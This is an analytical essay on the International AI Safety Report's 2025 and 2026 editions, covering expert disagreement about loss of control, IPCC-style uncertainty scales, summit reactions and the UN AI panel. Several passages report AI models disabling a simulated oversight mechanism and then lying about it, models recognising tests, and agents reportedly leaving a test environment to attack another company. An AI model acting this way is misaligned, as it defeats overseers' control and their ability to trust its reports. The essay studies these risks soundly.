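The measure would also need to include the failure rate that is acceptable for a model with given capabilities. For example, a model might need to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts when tests can only show that it fails less than once in 1,000. Its more dangerous successor might need to fail less than once in a million attempts, while better safeguards and tests show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assurance would be ten times stronger, but the shortfall would have grown from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100, so safeguards would be improving without keeping up with capabilities.

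Nobody appears to have built such a measure by late 2026. Developers still mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so there is no agreed second number. The prompt-injection series came closest to supplying the first, since it recorded results for several generations of models. But it used a fixed collection of attacks, had no target rate, and ended when Anthropic dropped the benchmark. Near-perfect scores on the old benchmark show that models resist nearly all the attacks it contains, but not whether the next model, which will be able to do more damage, is protected well enough.

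## What the contributors could and could not agree to say

Where no measurement settles a question, the Report relies on expert opinion, and the experts often disagree. The 2025 Report says in its opening pages that its 96 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 Report says more mildly that contributors differ on "some points" but all believe in constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI. Hardly anyone would object to that belief, so it reveals little about what 100 experts think of a particular risk.

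The UK government's 2024 rules require the International AI Safety Report to state clearly where experts agree, and to explain where and why "the wider expert community" disagrees. When the Report describes what "some experts" think, it is describing opinion in the field and does not disclose how its own contributors are divided.

Optimists and pessimists about AI can agree most easily on what is still unknown, because neither has to change their position to do so. In the 2025 Report, Bengio and colleagues found "broad consensus" that progress on six groups of questions would help, including how fast AI will improve, what level of risk should trigger safeguards and how models work internally.

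### How the editions describe loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only with extreme effort or losses, or not at all. Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about this, and some researchers today think it could end in human extinction.

In May 2024, Bengio wrote that some experts thought such scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and others saw them as "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". The 2025 Report, describing views about the next several years, kept these three groups but changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". By 2026, the Report described only two groups: experts who find the scenarios implausible, and experts who find them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because the harm could be so severe.

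The 2026 wording covers people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 80% could both believe that the risk merits attention. The sentence also has no time limit, so it includes people worried about the next five years as well as people worried about the next fifty. Bengio and colleagues did not explain the change, and it is not evidence that experts now agree more.

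Both editions present one judgement as settled, that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called this a "broad consensus". The chapter itself was more specific, stating that experts saw no "meaningful risk of active loss of control", in which an AI system itself undermines people's control over it. This statement does not cover passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, perhaps because their competitors do the same.

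In 2026, Bengio and colleagues stated the judgement as fact, without mentioning a consensus, and gave their reasons. Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a system might have to do to copy itself. Some models did worrying things in the laboratory. For example, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But models that behaved like this typically failed in basic ways, or researchers caught them. These findings all concern systems from before December 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

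For a policymaker, one conditional statement in the 2025 Report is more useful than the list of opinions. The Report concluded that nobody could rule out the arrival of systems capable of causing loss of control within several years if AI progress was extremely rapid, but that such systems were unlikely in that time if progress was slower. People with very different forecasts can accept this, because it turns much of the argument about loss of control into an argument about the speed of progress. However, the Report gave no probability for extremely rapid progress.

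### What a reader still cannot work out

A reader cannot tell how many experts hold each opinion. If nine of ten experts put the chance of loss of control at 0.1% and one puts it at 70%, their average estimate is about 7%. If nine choose 70% and one chooses 0.1%, the average is 63%. "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely" accurately describes both groups, yet a government might sensibly respond to them very differently.

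The references give little indication of how common each view is. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the opposite view, but these are examples and not a survey. The 2025 Report also mentions a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which several hundred researchers and developers signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures are evidence that many well-informed people take the risk seriously, but they do not show how many others refused to sign or how likely the signers think extinction is. The statement also does not explicitly mention loss of control, as Bengio had noted in 2024.

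It is also unclear which part of the problem the experts disagree about most. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues named three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must have a tendency to use their capabilities in that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to make payments. If an expert estimates the chance of each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is the product of the estimates. The numbers below are invented:

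| | Capable enough | Tendency | Opportunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Expert B | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Expert C | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

These three experts roughly match the three groups in the 2025 Report. A and C differ by at most a factor of eight on any single condition, but by a factor of about 160 in their final answers. Real estimates in this form would be far more useful than the words "implausible" and "likely". If experts disagreed mainly about opportunity, for example, better information on how companies deploy AI would narrow the gap most.

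Bengio offered no numbers because in 2024 there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control, and he wrote that the opinions of scientists "cannot replace this research". That is a good reason not to present a single figure as a finding, but a weaker one for not publishing the spread of opinion, clearly labelled as opinion. The 2026 Report includes forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, so it does not exclude forecasts in general.

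### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, describes uncertainty more formally than the Report does. According to the UK government, best practice at bodies such as the IPCC inspired the principles for the Report, but the writers did not adopt the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave climate scientists two scales. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement. "Likelihood" terms give ranges of probability: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. According to an IPCC passage reproduced by GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports,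 authors can base these terms on models, statistics or views elicited from experts. They can therefore use the likelihood scale even for events that have never happened.

On the confidence scale, the finding that AI systems in 2025 lacked the capabilities for loss of control might rate "high". Any forecast of whether later systems will cause it would probably rate "low", because the evidence is thin and experts disagree. The two ratings would quickly show a minister how differently to treat the two statements. In the introduction to the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish in prose between risks with robust evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, and risks for which the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory, but they do not grade each finding.

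On the scales, a word like "likely" can make an informed guess look like the result of a calculation. The definitions also help only if people apply them in the same way, so Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines about how they interpret the terms.

### Who approves the wording

The IPCC also gives governments a much larger role. Their delegates approve each summary for policymakers, though not the underlying chapters, line by line and by consensus at a meeting the scientists attend. A government that has accepted every line cannot easily dismiss the summary later. But a delegate can hold out for a softer sentence, and a full round of IPCC assessments takes several years.

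Bengio has the final say on the Report, so his team could publish two Key Updates within six weeks. That would be hard if delegates from 30 countries had to approve each line. The weakness of this arrangement is that a government's support for the Report shows only that it supports the process, and the government may still disagree with any sentence in the text.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate option for the UN's panel, in which an Advisory Council could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The council would aim for consensus on the whole report but could approve it by the same majority. In a council of 30, it would take 11 members to block the report. This was meant to make governments more willing to accept the result, though scientists would lose some control of the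 text.

Bengio could ask his writers to grade their confidence in their findings without giving any government power over the wording. Grading would take time, and the writers would argue about it, but those arguments would reveal disagreements that the phrase "some experts" now obscures. In 2024 Bengio wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were.

### Ireland's recorded dissent

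The Interim Report ends with a page of "differing views" from the Expert Advisory Panel. Both entries are from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

Seoighe's first objection was that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the text.

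He also asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects the information people receive, education and democratic processes, and to discuss regulation as well as technical solutions. He called it a "significant omission" that the Interim Report did not discuss the role of human rights assessments before AI systems are developed and deployed.

Seoighe did not dispute any particular finding about capabilities or safeguards. None of the other 31 members recorded an objection, though some may have had reservations they did not want to publish.

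One of the 2025 Report's key findings comes close to answering Seoighe's complaint about tone. Bengio and colleagues wrote that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", and stressed that people's choices will determine AI's future. They did not say whether they had Seoighe in mind. Neither full edition has a page of differing views, so a reader cannot tell whether the Panel's members were satisfied or left their disagreements unrecorded.

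### Policy, endorsement and company evidence

The ban on policy recommendations prevents the writers from answering the question that many readers care about most. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate. They could not say which is better. They could also report that nobody knows how likely loss of control must be before governments should require safeguards, but they could not propose a threshold.

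The ban on recommendations has a sensible purpose. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, does not make recommendations either. Mila says this is meant to keep the panel's work based on evidence and stop it becoming politicised. The argument is at least as strong for the Report, whose Panel includes nominees from governments with very different ideas about regulation.

Readers also cannot treat the Report as a statement signed by 100 people. In 2026 the disclaimer about contributors' views softened from "does not represent" to "does not necessarily represent", but readers still cannot assume that Geoffrey Hinton or Arvind Narayanan agrees with a particular sentence about loss of control.

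AI companies influence the Report through the evidence they publish. Bengio kept company representatives out of writing the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition, because they had driven most of the recent advances and had also researched ways to reduce the risks.

This dependence is easy to see in the sections on loss of control. The 2025 Report lists ten capabilities that might help an AI system escape control, and four of the five works it cites for the list have the asterisk that marks company research. Companies have thus done much to define what the tests measure. The evidence that models can recognise tests is more balanced. Bengio and colleagues cited two company documents and three works without an asterisk, so a sceptical reader does not have to rely on the developers' word.

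### The move to "emerging risks"

The 2026 Report dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental effects, market concentration, and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. It added a section on human autonomy, which covers how reliance on AI affects people's thinking and choices.

Bengio wrote that he narrowed the scope to emerging risks "following extensive consultation", but did not say whom he consulted. The introduction connects his argument about uncertainty at the frontier to the evidence dilemma, which is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. Bengio and colleagues also justified the scope by citing the Bletchley summit declaration, which emphasised risks at the frontier of AI. They acknowledged that the declaration recognised fairness, human rights and privacy too, and expected the UN's panel and others to cover these.

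This is a reasonable division of labour, but it has drawbacks. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were "already well established", and reported new evidence of subtler forms of bias. The narrower Report therefore leaves out some of the best-documented harms and gives more of its space to disputed ones. It is also inconsistent, since it still covers scams and fake sexual images, which are well established too. A reader who knows only the 2026 Report could easily conclude that bias and privacy matter less than they used to, which the Report never claims.

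The change also goes against Seoighe's 2024 request for more on human rights and society. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, makes the related point in a foreword to the 2026 Report that, for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions.

A subject handed to another body may still not get a firm answer. Mila reports that the UN panel's preliminary report found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint too uneven to support firm conclusions.

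### The United States drops out

The American nominee on the first two Panels was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025 the Panel still had an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, but the 2026 Report lists none.

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. The US government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked for one. Officials may have disliked the content. The decision may also have been part of a wider retreat from international cooperation that included leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

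The absence of US government backing makes little difference to the science in the 2026 Report and does not weaken its findings about safeguards. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report, and American companies still reviewed it.

The claim of international agreement became weaker. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 Report as an "internationally shared" assessment, which is still fair, since China, India and most of the large European countries are on the list. But most of the companies whose safeguards the Report assesses are American, and the US government, which has the most direct power over those companies, no longer supports it. Other governments can cite the Report as common ground among themselves, but they cannot assume that the US government accepts it as a starting point.

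If the Report had needed approval by consensus, as an IPCC summary does, American officials would have had to state their objections in front of the other governments, and might have obtained changes or blocked the text. Bengio's procedure let him publish without their agreement, but it left no public record of whether the United States objected to a particular finding, to the Report as a whole or only to joining.

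## Too alarmed or too mild: reactions in 2025 and 2026

Each full edition of the Report came out less than two weeks before an international summit on AI, and many of the early reactions came from people at those summits. They argued about how much the findings matter and what governments should do about them, but few disputed a finding about safeguards. Some of the most quoted statements of the period, including the US vice-president's speech in Paris, expressed general views on AI policy that conflict with the Report but don't address it directly.

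### Paris, February 2025

Bengio presented the 2025 Report at a Paris university on 6 February, four days before the main programme of the AI Action Summit. Some coverage got the Report's mandate wrong. According to a photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), the Report had "pushed for tighter regulations", which its rules forbid.

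The French hosts of the Paris AI Summit gave the Report little attention. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published two critical commentaries. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* says the organisers hung banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and played down "exaggerated anxieties" about risk. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the Report was discussed in a back room. Fifty-eight countries signed the closing statement, which does not mention the Report, as Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*.

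The bluntest direct criticism was about the Report's length. *AI Action Summit Report*, published on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The criticism is fair, since the Report runs to 298 pages, but it concerns whether busy officials will use the Report, not its findings. The ITU account also describes the Report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules".

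Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, took the opposite view in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), calling the Report "well done" and France "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". He repeated the Report's judgement that methods were nascent but progress was possible, and added his own view that there was not much time to make that progress. The Report does not say how much time there is.

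Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on open models for the 2025 Report, also praised it, but for showing a consensus on risks among experts with "wildly different opinions", as he told Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. He found even the passages on disagreement useful because they show where more research is needed.

In *Remarks* (2025), delivered on 11 February, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His four main points were about American technology, regulation, ideological bias and jobs. A minister could accept every finding in the Report and still side with Vance by giving more weight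 to the benefits that regulation might delay.

Business and free-market groups welcomed the speech in similarly general terms. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle, which the 2025 Report had stopped mentioning. Kapoor thought Vance was partly answering people who wanted to shut AI down, but told Ali that if governments openly disavow safety, companies will take ever greater risks with their products.

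People who wanted more urgency criticised the summit rather than the Report. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity", and that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the summit's statement. The UK, whose AI Security Institute houses the Report's secretariat, did not sign. Its spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

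### Between the summits

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case that the dangers are manageable. Stuart Russell argued the reverse throughout the year. In Shanghai that July, he urged developers to put safety ahead of competing to build black-box systems (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*). At a briefing on proposed international "red lines", he said companies should not build AGI, meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's, "until they know how to make it safe" (The Verge Today).

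These are general views about AI, not replies to the Report, although Narayanan and Russell were both senior advisers to its Second Key Update (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). The two Key Updates, which had no launch summit, seem to have caused little public argument. Their main message on safeguards was that the safeguards had improved but still failed, which gave neither side much support.

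### New Delhi, February 2026

Two technology news sites drew different conclusions from the 2026 Report. heise online reported that safety practices could not keep up. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) emphasised uncertainty, quoting the Report's statement that it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. Computer Weekly was closer to the text. It also noted that the new edition has little on bias, which is one of the drawbacks of the narrower scope.

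The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited the Report before the summit to argue that safety must receive as much attention as the race for capabilities and infrastructure. Few prominent statements at the summit engaged with the Report. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, complained that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also attacked "risk-focused obsessions", according to SpaceDaily. His government had declined to back the 2026 Report, but the forum he named was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so his criticism was also general rather than about the Report.

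Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described the event as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which ran safety events around the summit, regretted that shift. He said the word "safety" kept disappearing from the title and, he feared, from the agenda (Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect Summit in Delhi Focuses on Global Cooperation, Risks*).

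Governments had reasons other than hostility to safety research. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* attributes the new focus to many countries' fear that economic or regulatory barriers will exclude them from AI. According to figures in the 2026 Report that heise online highlighted, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but less than 10% does in large parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A minister in a country with such low use may reasonably worry more about never getting the technology than about its rare failures.

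### Where Bengio goes further than the Report

Bengio chairs the Report and also campaigns in his own name, so his statements in the two roles are easy to confuse. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview from the day the 2026 Report came out, marks some of his answers as his views as a researcher rather than as chair, but leaves others unmarked.

| Bengio's own statement | The Report on the same subject |
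|---|---|
| Science shows major risks on a time horizon that world leaders must take "much more seriously" (February 2025) | Experts disagree about whether the gravest risks are years or decades away |
| AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks (February 2026) | Safeguards are improving, and nobody knows if they will suffice for more capable systems |
| An international agreement is in countries' rational interest (February 2026) | No recommendation |
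| The use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians gets too little attention (February 2026) | The 2026 edition dropped its section on market concentration |

The first statement comes from a post quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), and the others come from the interview.

Bengio's remark about the pace of AI matters most, because the Report leaves that question open and Transformer does not mark his answer as a personal opinion. A journalist could easily report it as a finding. As evidence, Bengio cited hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, who had used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in attacks in late 2025. He said that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The case shows that real attackers got past the safeguards on a leading product, but not how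 quickly those safeguards were improving. Prompt injection was becoming somewhat harder in the same period.

Bengio's opinion still deserves weight, since few people have read as much of the evidence. But it is one expert's opinion, and the reviewers who tested the Report's wording have not tested it.

When asked in the same interview whether researchers would solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend) before AI transforms society, he was less certain than his reputation might suggest, replying, "I really don't know." He was also hopeful about diplomacy and thought countries would become more willing to cooperate as evidence of the risks accumulated.

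He goes furthest in a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He summarises the Report, then discusses catastrophic risk and his proposal for "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. He describes himself as a former "huge proponent" of AI's benefits who changed course out of love for his children, which is a good reason to change his career but not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

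### The optimists on how slowly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they do not mean that AI is minor. They begin by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Progress in AI models can be very fast while the other stages take decades.

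Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so they consider it a mistake to compare safeguards with the newest model's capabilities. In their view, safeguards have to keep up with deployment, which is slowest where errors do the most harm.

They have good historical evidence. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious road trials. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 systems that make predictions about people, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

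One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports the opposite view. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They use it to explain why hospitals are right to be cautious about complex models, but those hospitals had installed the tool, so caution in medicine did not prevent the failure. The misleading test result was an ordinary example of what the Report calls the evaluation gap.

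The Report cites evidence that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such comparisons ignore how intensively people use a technology and how much more a computer cost than a chatbot does. Better records of what people do with AI could settle most of this factual dispute.

Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, though, as its proponents now acknowledge. In May 2026 they published a second essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economics but not their view of risk. They write that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to change, and their argument about misuse relies on society's defences instead.

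### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with unimportant ones, so a machine that takes instructions dangerously literally should fail long before it has any power.

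A system that behaves well only until it gains power would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can catch deception with AI, look inside the model, and rely on further defences outside it.

The Report's findings on interpretability and on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, weaken this argument. Good behaviour in a test is less convincing evidence if the model can tell that it is in one. The defenders' advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may emerge, but developers could not rely on it when the two were writing.

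Here too the disagreement is mostly factual, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's account research can reduce it. They compare a speculative risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement settled which. If a risk is speculative in this sense, that is a reason to study it.

Optimists also say that laboratory results exaggerate the danger. Kapoor told Ali about a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. All the information involved was also on Wikipedia. He therefore wants researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do.

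This is the right question, but the answer from 2023 no longer holds. Newer models can troubleshoot virology experiments, which an encyclopedia can't do, and Anthropic has since judged that one of its own models could help someone make a known weapon. The Report gives the sceptics more support on loss of control. It says that models that misbehaved in experiments typically failed in basic ways or were caught.

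Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, is dismissive for another reason. At the VivaTech fair in 2026 he said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, and that people who believe otherwise are "LLM-pilled" (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he called for systems that are safe by design and complained that developers make language models safe only by fine-tuning. He shares the Report's view that current methods are weak, but his lack of concern is justified only if he is right about how far language models can go.

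### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic than the Report about safeguards inside AI models. They think models have an inherent and probably unfixable limitation, which is that people can get them to assist with misuse.

Their example is a phishing attack, in which a criminal sends an employee a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so refusing fails honest customers and complying may help a criminal. Companies can stop the attack more effectively with spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human criminals.

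Advocates of open-weight models use a related argument. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, and gave only a few organisations access. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether such a restriction controls the capability or only decides who can get it easily. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions delay wide access by a few months at most. Gaël Varoquaux, a senior adviser to the Report, has argued for openness for other reasons, saying that it enables innovation, helps reduce bias and counteracts the concentration of power (Varoquaux (2025)).

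The Report has partly adopted this position by including a section on resilience in 2026 and accepting that open models benefit research. But it points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. A few extra months can also be useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

They identify the weak point in their own case. In their second essay, they warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk" from AI-assisted attacks, and they call American efforts to improve resilience underwhelming. If a hospital has not patched its software, the model's safeguards may be all that prevents an amateur attacker from getting patients' records.

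The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how well defenders would do with the same tools, and partly about values, such as who should carry the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs an unusually strong justification to restrict a company because other people might misuse its tool. Someone who cares less about companies' liberty could accept all their evidence and still prefer restrictions.

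### Which technologies come with a guarantee?

The Report's most repeated finding, that no method can guarantee safety, sounds less alarming given the history of other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their second essay recounts how the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s because it would help criminals. Encryption did help criminals, but it also became the basis of online banking. If the government had first required proof that encryption was harmless, nobody could have provided it.

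Bengio and colleagues compared AI with industries such as nuclear power, but they never wrote that developers must have a guarantee before they release a model. Optimists can object to the choice of comparison. Companies in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation all went through periods of competing by neglecting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulation ended such races.

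The disagreement is about the standard of proof, and the right standard depends on how bad the worst accident could be. People accept cars without a guarantee of safety because one crash kills a few people at most, but they would not accept a nuclear reactor on the same terms. This may be why all sides bring up nuclear power. Kratsios warned against letting AI follow the path of nuclear power, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame a public backlash for severely limiting nuclear power's use. Russell holds up the nuclear industry as a good example because its engineers did not build plants "until they had some idea how to stop them from exploding".

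### The pessimists on wording and scaling

Pessimists can accept nearly everything the Report says about safeguards and still find it too mild. The 2025 edition put "nascent" and "progress is possible" into one key finding, while the statement that no practical technique offers even an approximate guarantee was in the third chapter. Most people would refuse to board a new airliner if a report said the same about its safeguards. The differing accounts in heise online and Computer Weekly also suggest that readers can take quite different messages from balanced wording.

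The Report's defence is that both halves of the finding were true. Safeguards against misuse did improve in the following year. Harsher language might also have lost the Report the support of contributors like Kapoor, and so the agreement among opponents that he thought was its main value. Both sides accept the underlying facts but disagree about emphasis and about whether it is worse to frighten readers or to reassure them.

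Russell's position has the more drastic consequence that developers should not build a much more capable system if they do not know how to make it safe. His nuclear comparison sets a fairly low bar, since having "some idea" of how to prevent an explosion is far less demanding than meeting a one-in-a-million limit. But he would still stop companies from building such systems, which the largest of them are trying to do.

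Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that building a system is not the dangerous part. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which would make today's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. A company could then face a dangerous system in its laboratory before any hospital or bank had adopted it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants Narayanan and Kapoor their points about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that they understate what is coming.

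Some laboratory leaders also expected rapid progress. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that, at the time of the summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could arrive within five years, and Amodei predicted human-level AI by 2027, or "almost certainly" by 2030. Their companies may gain from such forecasts, but the industry cannot easily call Russell's worry premature while its leaders make them.

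The Report cannot settle this dispute because it gives no probabilities for how fast AI will advance. Even two people who both put the chance of disaster at 5% could disagree about who has the burden of proof. Russell wants developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, while Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who propose restrictions to justify them.

### Would recommendations have helped?

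The last complaint is that the Report describes an alarming situation but proposes nothing to address it. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, said at the red-lines briefing that company policies "fall short for real enforcement" and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth" (The Verge Today). The Report is not allowed to make such recommendations, so they are left to campaigners, whom governments find easier to ignore.

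According to Transformer, the writers hope to influence policy by informing people. Bengio said in his interview that it is up to policymakers to act, because AI is advancing faster than efforts to manage its risks. The Report's neutrality did not stop the French organisers from sidelining it, or at least one newspaper from telling its readers that the Report favoured tighter regulation.

But there is little sign that recommendations would have done better. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote some for the New Delhi summit, under the names of its founder, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, but the governments there agreed to nothing binding.

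## From February to December 2026: the UN panel's findings and the test of events

No full edition has followed the 2026 Report, but two later developments bear on its judgements. On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, published a preliminary report covering many of the same topics. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and attacked another company. Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute became public within weeks.

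### A second international panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, according to Mila. They are jointly responsible for their text, whereas Bengio has the final say on the Report. Two of the panel's members are from the United States, whose government declined to back the 2026 Report. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the presence of these two doesn't indicate that the US government has changed its position.

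Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" among its members, though no member has to endorse every point. The Report claims less agreement among its 100 contributors.

The UN panel is also a standing body. It can publish short briefs on urgent subjects, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, before governments meet in New York that May to discuss AI governance. The General Assembly's resolution excludes military uses of AI from its work. Its scope is otherwise very wide and includes jobs, children's rights, the environment and the languages that AI serves badly, so it covers most of what the 2026 Report dropped. As a result, it devotes only a few pages to safeguards, and the 2026 Report is still much more detailed on whether they work.

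### A firmer verdict from much of the same evidence

The UN's web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The *Preliminary Report* itself is nearly as blunt, stating that AI development already outpaces the capacity to reduce its risks and govern it. None of the International AI Safety Report's executive summaries makes so strong a claim.

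The panel has good figures for the growth of AI capabilities but no comparable series for safeguards. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and on FrontierMath from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On safeguards, the panel reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. That figure is a maximum from a single period, so it shows that a safeguard was weak but not whether it was getting stronger. The panel also cites the 2026 Report for several of its judgements on risk, and the same person chairs both bodies, so a minister should not count their agreement as two independent opinions.

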